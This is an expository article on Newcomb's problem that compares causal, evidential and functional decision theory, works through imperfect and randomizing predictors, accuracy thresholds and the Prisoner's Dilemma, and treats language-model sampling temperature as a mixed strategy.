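# Noise, randomization and imperfect predictors in Newcomb's problem and its relatives

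## Newcomb's problem, three decision theories and two kinds of noise

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people ought to choose when they are unsure of the outcome. Before a person chooses, someone predicts her choice and sets her payoff based on that prediction. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Philosophers usually assume that the predictor is almost never wrong and that the chooser simply picks an act. But predictors can be wrong more often, and choosers can toss a coin or be computer programs whose output is partly random.

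### The problem and its payoffs

The chooser faces two boxes. A transparent box holds a small sure prize, K = $1,000. An opaque box holds either a large prize, M = $1,000,000, or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever is inside. The predictor has already forecast her choice. He put M in the opaque box if he expected one-boxing and left it empty if he expected two-boxing. The chooser knows all of this except which forecast he made.

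| | He forecast one-boxing (opaque box full) | He forecast two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) spells out several background conditions that usually go unstated. Nobody can alter the boxes once the predictor has filled them. The chooser has ample time to think after that point, because her earlier thinking might have causally influenced the prediction, which would leave little to argue about. She plays once. She cares only about the money, and values it in proportion to the amount. This last assumption is a convenience, because if the last dollar of a million matters less to her than the first, one can adjust the prizes so that their values to her have the intended proportions.

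People disagree about what she should do, and most find their own answer obvious. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, published in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column in 1974, Nozick sorted the first 148 letters from readers trying to resolve the paradox. Eighty-nine favored one box, 37 favored two, and the other 22 proposed some form of cheating or thought the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

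### Three decision theories

Under all three decision theories, a rational chooser maximizes expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if she performs the act, then adds the products. The theories differ on what "if she performs the act" means.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), she picks the act with the best expected causal effects, holding constant whatever her act cannot influence. The opaque box is already full or empty, so she uses the same probability that it is full whichever act she considers.

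An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act that would be the best news. She uses probabilities conditional on the act, so a correlation between her act and an outcome counts even if the act doesn't cause the outcome. In the notation of Sjölander (2026), *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, she maximizes E(U | A = a), her expected utility given that she in fact does a, whereas a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) maximizes E(U(a)), her expected utility if an outside intervention set her act to a.

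Functional decision theory (FDT) is newer. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that the chooser treat her decision as the output of a procedure and pick the output that does best, counting every place where someone runs or models that procedure. They compare the chooser and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who imagines the sum coming out differently on one has to imagine it coming out differently on both.

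### What each theory recommends

In CDT, if the chooser's probability that the opaque box is full is q, one-boxing is worth qM to her and two-boxing is worth qM + K. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so she takes both boxes and never has to estimate q. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would leave the chooser better off. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty, so the chooser can take that advice without waiting for it.

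For EDT one needs the predictor's accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares set it at 99%. Conditional on one-boxing, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, which makes one-boxing worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Their text prints $999,000 at this point, evidently a slip, since they give $990,000 when they repeat the sum for FDT.) Conditional on two-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.01:

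0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

One-boxing wins by $979,000.

A follower of FDT gets the same two figures by different reasoning. She imagines her decision procedure yielding "one box", and the forecast changes with it because the predictor based it on a model of that procedure. This reasoning depends on how the predictor works, and his record alone would not support it. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping the cancer $1,000,000, so the payoffs match those in the table above. A follower of EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Followers of FDT and CDT both smoke, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning.

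FDT is also less finished than its rivals. Applying it requires a map of everything that depends on the procedure's output, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that how to infer such a map from observation is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. The map is easy to draw when the predictor runs a near-perfect simulation of the chooser, but when he relies on a rough model of her, it is much harder to judge how much of his forecast depends on her procedure.

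The case for one-boxing rests largely on the fact that one-boxers tend to leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. Defenders of CDT answer that the millionaires already had a full box in front of them and would have gained even more by taking both. The textbook chapter points out that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but switching to business class doesn't make anyone rich. Many defenders of CDT concede, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that someone who expects to meet the predictor may have good reason to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, even if one-boxing is irrational when the moment comes. This concession matters when choosers can randomize, because a chooser might settle on her odds before the forecast, and the predictor might respond to them.

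### Errors in the prediction, randomness in the choice

Noise can enter the problem at two points. The predictor may misread a chooser who would do the same thing every time. Or he may know everything about her and still be wrong, because a chance event settles her act after he has made his forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares mention both in one sentence and say that either one weakens the dependence between forecast and act without eliminating it. That seems right, but the two can have quite different consequences for the chooser even when the predictor's accuracy is the same.

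Let R stand for that accuracy, the probability that the forecast is right given the choice made, and suppose R = 0.8.

In the first case, each chooser's act is already settled, and the predictor misreads one chooser in five at random. For a chooser who has not yet made up her mind, her own act is evidence about what the opaque box contains. The box is full with probability 0.8 if she one-boxes and 0.2 if she two-boxes. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, so it still disagrees with CDT, which recommends two-boxing.

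Now take a population that Neal describes. Everybody randomizes, by some device whose result the predictor cannot foresee. Half of the choosers one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart without error, and he forecasts each person's likelier act. He is right 80% of the time about those who end up one-boxing, and 80% of the time about those who end up two-boxing, so an outside observer would record the same R as before. But a chooser who knows that she has settled on 0.8 can work out that he must have forecast one-boxing. The million is there however her device falls. One-boxing will pay her exactly $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, and at that moment EDT favors two boxes just as CDT does. (If she is the sort of person who would act on this discovery, she was never someone who one-boxes with probability 0.8, and a good predictor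 would have placed her elsewhere.)

The kind of noise depends partly on what the predictor can find out. Neal imagines a chooser who adds up the digits of her phone number and takes one box if the total is even. The result is effectively random to her until she does the sum, but a predictor who can simulate her thoughts in detail could do the sum first.

### Mixed strategies and sampling temperature

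A mixed strategy is a way of choosing by a chance device with set probabilities. In Newcomb's problem a single number describes it, the probability p of one-boxing. The two ordinary acts are the extremes p = 1 and p = 0, and a fair coin is p = 0.5. Since the chooser takes the opaque box either way, her expected winnings are always

M × (probability that the opaque box is full) + K × (1 − p).

Compared with plain one-boxing, flipping a fair coin adds $500 on average from the transparent box, and no device can add more than $1,000. The rest of the payoff depends on how the predictor responds to people who use such devices. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for them, a restriction Neal considers unmotivated because randomizing is so common in ordinary games.

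Language models follow mixed strategies as a matter of course. Such a model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the steps: the model computes a score for every token that could come next, a formula converts the scores into probabilities, and a component called the decoder may then draw a token using a pseudo-random number generator. The sampling temperature T controls how closely the probabilities follow the scores. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on checking language models' behavior, gives the usual formula, in which a token with score z has probability exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. If only two tokens are in play, one for each act, this reduces to

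p = 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)),

where d is the score for one-boxing minus the score for two-boxing.

A model with d = 2 leans towards one-boxing, and at T = 1 it one-boxes with probability 0.88. Halving the temperature raises this to 0.98, and doubling it lowers it to 0.73. As T approaches zero, the model takes the likelier token, which engineers call greedy decoding. As T grows without limit, p falls towards 0.5. A model with d = 0 one-boxes with probability 0.5 at every positive temperature. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that every token keeps a nonzero probability at any positive temperature. Even with d = 10 and T = 1, the model would take both boxes about once in 22,000 runs.

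The formula covers a single draw between two tokens, but a model that writes out its reasoning first makes hundreds of draws before it announces a choice. Hydari and Iqbal explain how a small difference in one early token can cascade into a different action, so in practice p describes the whole run, and one would have to estimate it by running the model many times. The word "random" also needs care. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the output is a deterministic function of the model's weights, its input, the decoding procedure, the numerical details of the computation and the state of the random number generator. A predictor who has all of these can run the model in advance and see exactly what it will do, while one who lacks only the generator's state, which plays the role of the phone number here, can at best know p.

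### Three questions for any noisy case

The chooser needs to know more than the predictor's overall accuracy. She also needs to know whether the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, and whether that accuracy still applies to her, given what she knows about herself.

Whether randomizing helps depends almost entirely on whether the predictor fills the opaque box for someone whose p lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the transparent box can never add more than $1,000.

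With these prizes, EDT and CDT recommend different acts as soon as R exceeds 0.5005. But the theories can still agree when the predictor is much better than a coin. Neal's randomizers face a predictor who is right 80% of the time, and once they know their own odds, both theories recommend the same act.

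## Stating what the predictor's accuracy means

Suppose a predictor has been right about 95% of the people he has met, and 95% of them took both boxes. He could have earned that record by predicting two-boxing every time, without looking at anyone. The opaque box would always have been empty, and a chooser who knew his method would take both boxes under all three decision theories. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker at first understood Newcomb's problem this way. In a recollection that Neal quotes, he thought almost everyone would obviously two-box, so a predictor could be about 90% accurate by predicting that for everyone. He later realized he was wrong about what people choose, but he was right that such a record is little evidence that a predictor can tell one-boxers from two-boxers.

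### One record, three predictors

Suppose 100 of 2,000 choosers take one box and the other 1,900 take both. Each predictor below predicts 1,900 of the 2,000 choices correctly, or 95%.

| Predictor | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Chance of a full box if she one-boxes | Chance of a full box if she two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts two-boxing | 0 of 100 | 1,900 of 1,900 | 0 | 0 |
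| Equally good with both kinds | 95 of 100 | 1,805 of 1,900 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Never misses a one-boxer | 100 of 100 | 1,800 of 1,900 | 1 | 0.053 |

A chooser therefore needs two figures. R1 is the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing, given that she one-boxes, and R2 is the probability that he forecast two-boxing, given that she two-boxes. His overall accuracy is the average of R1 and R2, weighted by how many people choose each way. In this population R2 counts nineteen times as much as R1, so being wrong about every one-boxer would lower his overall accuracy by at most five percentage points.

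EDT already requires the accuracy in this form because it uses probabilities conditional on the act. The box is full with probability R1 if the agent one-boxes and 1 − R2 if she two-boxes. If these two probabilities are equal, she learns nothing about the box from her own act, even if the predictor's overall accuracy is high.

In *Newcomb's many problems*, first published in 1975, Levi (1978) based an objection on the difference between the overall record and these two figures. As Neal summarizes it, Levi took "highly accurate" to mean that the forecasts are nearly always right overall. That doesn't guarantee that R1 and R2 are both high when one act is much more common than the other. EDT needs both figures, so Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution. Neal replies that it is natural to read the stipulation as a claim about the predictor's skill and to state his accuracy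 separately for one-boxers and two-boxers. (Neal usually sets R1 = R2 = R for simplicity.) This repairs the thought experiment by adding a premise, but Levi's objection still applies to anyone who has only a track record to go on.

### Does the problem contain two games?

Wolpert and Benford (2018), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, object more broadly that the usual statement of the problem conflates two different games. They represent each game by a Bayes net, a diagram of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached. In the first game, a chooser called Fearful assumes that the predictor fixes R1 and R2, while she decides only how likely she is to one-box. She should one-box if R1 and R2 are high enough. In the second, a chooser called Realist assumes that the predictor fixes only how often he forecasts one-boxing, and that her choice is statistically independent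 of his forecast, so she should two-box.

These assumptions conflict. Suppose a chooser one-boxes half the time. If R1 = R2 = 0.9, the predictor is right about her 90% of the time. But if her choice is independent of his forecast, he is right half the time, whatever he predicts. Wolpert and Benford prove that the conflict arises at any fixed accuracy above one half, unless the chooser is certain to make one particular choice. They conclude that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox, although it still matters to Fearful, who should one-box only if it is high enough.

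Neal answers that Realist's assumption removes the defining feature of the problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. Defenders of CDT don't need that assumption, because they can accept that forecasts and choices match 90% of the time and still leave the correlation out when they work out what an act would cause. Neal's reply seems right, and another part of Wolpert and Benford's argument supports it. They say their analysis would be unchanged if the "prediction" came after the choice, even if the predictor just watched the chooser. But a follower of CDT would one-box if someone filled the box after watching her choose, based on what she chose. An analysis that treats the two cases alike leaves out the causal order, which is her whole reason for two-boxing.

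### A predictor built from population groups

A predictor doesn't need any special insight into individuals to achieve respectable values of R1 and R2. Neal describes one who sorts people by facts such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. He finds out how often the people in each group one-box and bases his forecasts on that. In Neal's example, one group contains 80% of the population and one-boxes 5% of the time, while the other contains 20% and one-boxes 55% of the time. Out of 1,000 people, that gives:

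| | Large group | Small group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Two-boxers | 760 | 90 | 850 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The obvious method is to predict the more common act in each group, which is two-boxing in the large group and one-boxing in the small group. The predictor is then correct for 110 of the 150 one-boxers, so R1 = 0.733, and for 760 of the 850 two-boxers, so R2 = 0.894.

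To make the two accuracies equal, he has to identify more one-boxers. All the ones he misses are in the large group, and he can't tell them from their neighbors. What he can do is forecast one-boxing for a randomly chosen fraction f of the large group:

R1 = (110 + 40f)/150 and R2 = 760(1 − f)/850.

Both are 0.770 when f is about 0.139. Neal finds that this is the highest equal accuracy possible with these groups.

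Randomizing lowers the predictor's overall accuracy from 87% to 77%, since he gets about six more one-boxers right but about 105 more two-boxers wrong. Predicting two-boxing for all 1,000 people would be more accurate, at 85%, despite being wrong about every one-boxer. The only benefit of randomizing is a single R that holds for both kinds of chooser, as the standard statement of the problem requires. A follower of EDT could use the separate accuracies, 0.733 and 0.894, just as well.

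One-boxing rates are hard to estimate because people may answer a hypothetical question differently from how they would act with real money at stake. Neal therefore has the predictor trick a sample of people into believing that they face a real predictor of accuracy R. If the observed rates don't allow the predictor to reach R, he announces a lower figure to a fresh sample, and repeats this until he finds one he can achieve. Neal admits that there might be no achievable figure above 0.5005, where EDT and CDT start to recommend different choices, but he thinks this is unlikely.

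### When the population figure applies to one person

Suppose that a chooser faces the predictor with R = 0.77 and has no idea which group she belongs to. Before she acts, her probability of being in the small group is 0.2. One-boxing is commoner there, so this probability rises to 0.733 if she one-boxes and falls to 0.106 if she two-boxes. The predictor fills the box for everyone in the small group and for 13.9% of the large group. If she one-boxes, the box is full with probability

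0.733 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.77,

and if she two-boxes, with probability

0.106 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.23.

The population figure applies to her exactly.

Now suppose she learns that she is in the large group and how the predictor treats that group. The box is full with probability 0.139 whichever act she chooses, so EDT values one-boxing at $139,000 and two-boxing at $140,000. If she learns instead that she is in the small group, she is sure of the million either way, and two-boxing is again worth $1,000 more. Her act was evidence about the box only because it was evidence about her group. Once she knows her group and how the predictor treats it, her act gives her no further evidence about the forecast (her knowledge "screens off" the act). EDT and CDT now both recommend two-boxing, although the predictor's accuracy across the population is still 0.77.

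Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) overlook this in a story that Neal criticizes. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant says she is, takes both boxes, and finds the opaque one empty. Viger, Hefer and Viger seem to mock her for taking both. But she knows what Cassandra asked and that her fellow students overwhelmingly favor two boxes, so she can work out beforehand that the opaque box is empty and that she will leave with money only if she takes both.

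Some defenders of EDT have argued that self-knowledge will screen off the act for any sophisticated chooser. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates the idea with an imaginary tickle in the little finger, which a chooser feels only when the box is full. Once she has noticed whether she feels it, her act gives her no further evidence about the box. Ellery Eells argued that a chooser's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, known as a metatickle, can screen off the act in the same way. On his account, whatever the predictor detects in a rational chooser must influence her through her beliefs and desires. If she knows those, she learns nothing more about the box from her act, and EDT recommends taking two boxes.

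Huttegger describes a difficulty that Brian Skyrms found in this. Skyrms assumed that the evidential link between act and box is strong while the chooser is undecided and fades as she becomes sure of either act. An undecided chooser will then lean towards one-boxing, and the link will weaken as she does, until the two acts look equally good. She stops there and never reaches two-boxing. Huttegger offers other models of deliberation in which she reaches two-boxing, but he grants that EDT and CDT can still conflict for someone who expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

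Neal's simpler objection to Eells is that everyone in Newcomb's problem has the same relevant beliefs and wants the same money, so people who choose differently must be reasoning differently. A chooser could know all her beliefs and desires and still learn something from seeing what her reasoning concludes. Eells assumes that everyone involved is rational, but perfectly rational people would all choose alike, so predicting them would be trivial.

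Most real choosers know a lot about themselves and very little about the predictor's data. Neal calculates what they should believe when R = 0.7. A chooser who knows her group, but not how its members tend to choose, should still put the predictor's accuracy at 0.7 if the two groups are the same size. If the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, she should put it at 0.717 in the larger group and 0.631 in the smaller. Traits that only she knows about can make more difference. With groups of equal size, someone with a private trait that only a fifth of people share should put the predictor's accuracy at about 0.56, while someone without it should put it at about 0.73. The predictor's record depends mostly on the common sort of person, so he can do badly with the rarer sort without hurting it much. For the same reason, as Neal points out, someone can more easily think herself an exception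 to a 90% record than to a 99.99% one.

A nearly indifferent chooser has a more specific reason for doubt. A passing distraction may settle what she does, and unless the predictor can simulate her in great detail, he may have nothing to detect in advance. Suppose 90% of people lean firmly one way or the other, and he is right about 99% of them. The other 10% waver, and he is right about half of them. His overall record is

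0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941.

Suppose the predictor is right about half of the waverers who take one box and half of those who take both. A chooser who knows that she is a waverer should then use 0.5 as the predictor's accuracy, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

Ignorance can also make a predictor count as accurate when he has no ability to tell people apart. In what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody, namely the act that most people choose. Suppose everyone knows that the majority is 80%, but nobody knows which act it favors. The predictor is right about everyone who chooses one way and wrong about everyone who chooses the other. Yet a chooser who considers herself typical, and who starts with even odds on which act is commoner, should reason that if she one-boxes, one-boxers are in the majority with probability

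(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

By the same reasoning, if she two-boxes, two-boxers are in the majority with probability 0.8. EDT therefore recommends one box, as it would against a skilled predictor with R = 0.8. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer. Neal uses the case to defend CDT, since one-boxers here can't cite higher winnings in support of their choice. The case also qualifies the example of the predictor who always forecasts two-boxing. A chooser can dismiss his record only if she knows which act he always forecasts.

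### Shafir and Tversky's invented program

In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported what people did when they believed they were facing such a predictor. Their main interest was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate without knowing the other's choice. After several dozen questions about such games, they gave each of their 40 subjects a Newcomb problem with points in place of dollars, 20 in one box and either 250 or nothing in the other. They told the subjects that a program developed at MIT had analyzed their earlier answers and predicted their choice. They also said that, so far, 92% of those who took only the uncertain box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. In the notation used here, R1 was 0.92 and R2 was 0.83.

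Of the 40 subjects, 65% took one box. On the stated figures, one-boxing had an expected value of 0.92 × 250 = 230 points and two-boxing 0.17 × 250 + 20 = 62.5, so most subjects did what EDT recommends. But Shafir and Tversky had made up both the program and its record, so the experiment is evidence about how people respond to a claimed accuracy, not about whether a predictor could achieve it.

Neal doubts that the subjects faced a genuine Newcomb problem. Only about a dollar was at stake and the session took about 40 minutes, so they had little reason to examine the claim or think for long. They also may not have believed that the figures applied to them personally. The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested that they took the program to be detecting their initial inclinations. If so, once a subject had noticed her own inclination, her act gave her no further evidence about the prediction, and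 EDT would have recommended taking both boxes. Neal agrees that this would follow, but he sees little reason to think that the subjects understood the program that way.

Shafir and Tversky looked afterwards for a rule that would have predicted the choices from the earlier answers. They found one that correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule and measured its accuracy using the same 40 people. For a fairer test, researchers would need new subjects and would have to tell them the true accuracy, since the claim of 92% and 83% may have affected what the original subjects chose.

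### Signs of a misread accuracy figure

An overall accuracy percentage is a warning sign if it comes without the number of people who chose each act. The percentage should at least beat the score from always predicting the more common act. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, always predicting one-boxing would have been correct for 26 of the 40 subjects, and the fitted rule was correct for 28. On that comparison the rule looks almost worthless. It looks better when accuracy is given separately for one-boxers and two-boxers (70% and 71%), because always predicting one-boxing is wrong for every two-boxer.

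Another sign is a percentage calculated over the forecasts instead of the choices. Neal's group-based predictor with R = 0.77 forecasts one-boxing for about 311 people in every 1,000, and about 116 of them one-box. Only 37% of those forecasts are correct, which could make the predictor seem bad at spotting one-boxers, although he spots 77% of them. His forecasts of two-boxing are right 95% of the time. Neither 37% nor 95% can replace R1 or R2 in an EDT calculation.

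Even a correct R can mislead a chooser who keeps using it after learning more about herself. In another of Neal's examples, a tenth of the population one-boxes 40% of the time and everyone else always two-boxes. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for 94% of the smaller group and for nobody else, which gives R = 0.94 for both one-boxers and two-boxers. Within the smaller group, only 41% of his forecasts are right. A member of that group who knows all this should assign probability 0.94 to a full box whatever she chooses, and if she takes both boxes, his forecast was almost certainly wrong.

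## Calculating the accuracy at which the theories part

A chooser who has values of R1 and R2 that apply to her can work out EDT's recommendation with one subtraction. If she one-boxes, the opaque box is full with probability R1, so one-boxing is worth R1 × M. If she two-boxes, the box is full with probability 1 − R2 and she also gets the small prize, so two-boxing is worth (1 − R2) × M + K. EDT's expected gain from one-boxing is the difference:

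(R1 + R2 − 1) × M − K.

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing when

R1 + R2 > 1 + K/M,

which is 1.001 for the usual prizes. If the predictor is equally accurate for both kinds of chooser, the gain is (2R − 1) × M − K and the condition becomes

R > 1/2 + K/(2M) = 0.5005.

R1 + R2 − 1 is the difference between a one-boxer's chance of a full box and a two-boxer's. If a full box holds $1,000,000, a difference of one in a thousand is worth $1,000 in expectation, which is the amount a one-boxer gives up by leaving the other box.

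| R | EDT's value for one-boxing | EDT's value for two-boxing | EDT's gain from one-boxing | CDT's gain from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 | $19,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 | $1,000 |

Each percentage point of accuracy adds $20,000 to EDT's gain from one-boxing. The last column never changes because a follower of CDT uses the same probability of a full box for both acts. At R = 0.6, where Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes, EDT favors one box by $199,000. FDT has the same threshold as EDT if R measures how often a model of the chooser's decision procedure gives the same output as the procedure.

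### When the box is probably empty

EDT can recommend one-boxing even when R1 is low. Suppose R1 = 0.2 and R2 = 0.9, so that the predictor recognizes most two-boxers but only one in five one-boxers. The sum is 1.1, above the threshold of 1.001. The expected payoff is $200,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so EDT recommends one-boxing even though the box will probably be empty whichever act she chooses. Four out of five one-boxers leave with nothing, while every two-boxer leaves with at least $1,000.

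A low chance of a large prize is no special difficulty for EDT. Suppose a $1,000 lottery ticket would raise someone's chance of winning $1 million from 10% to 20%. If she cares only about expected winnings, she should buy it under any of the three theories, although she will probably win nothing. The real objection to EDT is that buying the ticket would cause her chances to improve, whereas one-boxing would only be evidence of better chances. Defenders of CDT would make the same objection if R1 and R2 were both 0.99.

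The example undermines one popular argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers usually leave with $1 million. Although one-boxers do better on average here, the typical one-boxer leaves with nothing and the typical two-boxer leaves with $1,000.

### Other prizes and the value of money

The threshold depends on the prizes only through the ratio K/M. Neal notes that authors sometimes make M only 100 or 10 times K, perhaps to make it more plausible that the chooser values money in proportion to its amount. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román, 2024), for instance, uses prizes of $10 and $1. The threshold is 0.505 when M is 100 times K, 0.55 when it is 10 times K, and 0.75 when it is twice K. If the prizes are equal, no accuracy is high enough, because even a perfect predictor would only make the two acts equally good.

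With Shafir and Tversky's prizes of 250 and 20 points, the threshold is 0.54, or 1.08 for R1 + R2. The accuracies they announced add up to 1.75. The accuracies of the rule they fitted afterwards add up to 1.41, so EDT would still have recommended one box if the rule had done as well with new subjects.

Most people value an extra thousand dollars less when they are already rich. One common way to represent this is logarithmic utility, on which equal percentage increases in wealth are equally valuable. Take a chooser with $10,000 of her own, and measure utility by the natural logarithm of her final wealth divided by $10,000:

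| She receives | Final wealth | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10,000 | 0 |
| $1,000 | $11,000 | 0.0953 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,010,000 | 4.6151 |
| $1,001,000 | $1,011,000 | 4.6161 |

EDT now recommends one-boxing when

4.6151R > 0.0953R + 4.6161(1 − R),

that is, when R exceeds 4.6161/9.1359, or about 0.505.

The thousand on its own is now worth about 2% as much to her as the million, instead of 0.1%, but the threshold has barely moved. It rises more for poorer choosers, to 0.526 for someone with $1,000 of her own and 0.575 for someone with $100. CDT still recommends two-boxing for all of them, because extra money is always worth something to them.

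### When the chooser is unsure of the accuracy

Suppose a chooser thinks the predictor is equally likely to have an accuracy of 0.9 or 0.5. EDT's gain from one-boxing would be $799,000 in the first case and −$1,000 in the second, an average of $399,000. She gets the same answer by using the mean accuracy, 0.7, because the gain rises by the same amount for every percentage point of accuracy. Using the mean also works with logarithmic utility, since expected utility is still linear in the probabilities.

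Doubts about the predictor therefore seldom bring EDT into line with CDT. Suppose the chooser thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that the predictor's accuracy is 0.9, and that otherwise it is 0.5. His mean accuracy is then 0.5008, and EDT still recommends one-boxing, which has an expected value $600 higher than two-boxing. EDT would recommend two-boxing if she were even more certain that he had no skill, or if she thought him as likely to be worse than chance as better.

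A chooser has to be careful if her own act is evidence about how accurate the predictor is. In Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem, where everyone gets the same forecast, either R1 = 1 and R2 = 0, or R1 = 0 and R2 = 1. If she gives these pairs even odds and averages them, she gets 0.5 for both R1 and R2, and EDT seems to recommend two boxes. But her own act is evidence about which pair is correct, so she should average R1 using her probabilities given that she one-boxes, and R2 using her probabilities given that she two-boxes. With an 80% majority, both averages are 0.8, and EDT recommends one box.

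### Lewis and the Prisoner's Dilemma

David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, used the low threshold to argue that Newcomb problems are common in ordinary life. He averaged the chooser's confidence that the process predicts correctly if she takes the thousand and her confidence that it does if she declines it. The two conceptions of rationality disagree exactly when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. This is the condition R1 + R2 > 1 + K/M with both sides divided by two.

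Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already shown that the Prisoner's Dilemma has the payoff structure of a Newcomb problem made symmetrical between two players. Lewis argued that they are the same problem. He imagined two separated prisoners, each free to take $1,000 from a transparent box. Each of them receives a million if, and only if, the other leaves the thousand alone. One prisoner's winnings are as follows:

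| | Partner leaves his thousand | Partner takes his thousand |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves hers | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes hers | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the partner's choice in place of the forecast. Lewis defended this substitution in stages. The forecast doesn't have to come before the choice, provided that the choice can't affect it. No one has to make a forecast at all, as long as the million depends on some process that could have justified one. Simulation is such a process, so the million could depend on what a replica of the chooser does in a replica of her situation. A replica can be inexact, and the most readily available kind is another person in the same predicament. Since the threshold is only 0.5005, her partner doesn't have to resemble her closely.

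Lewis would take the thousand however alike the prisoners were. But he granted that some versions produce no disagreement, because the prisoners are too different, the thousand is worth too much compared with the million, or both are likely to choose at random. Randomness can remove the disagreement even if the prisoners are exact duplicates. Suppose each leaves the thousand with probability 0.9, independently of the other, and both know this. They will make the same choice 82% of the time. But the partner leaves his thousand with probability 0.9 whatever she does, so R1 = 0.9, R2 = 0.1 and their sum is 1. The sum is 1 whatever probability they share, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking the thousand.

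The threshold is much higher in the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that game theorists often use. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose a player thinks that her partner will make the same choice as she does with probability a, whichever she chooses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, a follower of EDT weights the payoffs by the partner's probabilities conditional on her own act:

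Cooperating: 3a + 0 × (1 − a) = 3a

Defecting: 1 × a + 5 × (1 − a) = 5 − 4a

Cooperating is better when a exceeds 5/7, or about 0.714. CDT recommends defecting whatever a is, since defecting earns 2 more points than cooperating if the partner cooperates and 1 more if he defects.

For other payoffs, let T be the payoff for defecting alone, C for mutual cooperation, D for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. EDT recommends cooperation when

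a > (T − S)/((T − S) + (C − D)).

With Lewis's prizes, this gives 0.5005 again. In an example from the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, two prisoners each serve five years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight years. The threshold is 8/12, or 0.667. If a prisoner is 80% confident that her partner will do as she does, she expects to serve 2.4 years if she stays silent and 4 if she confesses, so EDT recommends silence.

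Lewis can average the two accuracies only because the thousand is worth the same to each prisoner whatever the other does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the two accuracies need different weights. If a1 is the probability that the other player's choice matches hers when she cooperates, and a2 the probability that it does when she defects, EDT recommends cooperation when 3a1 + 4a2 > 5. It therefore recommends cooperating when a1 = 0.6 and a2 = 0.85 but defecting when the two values are swapped, although the average is 0.725 in both cases.

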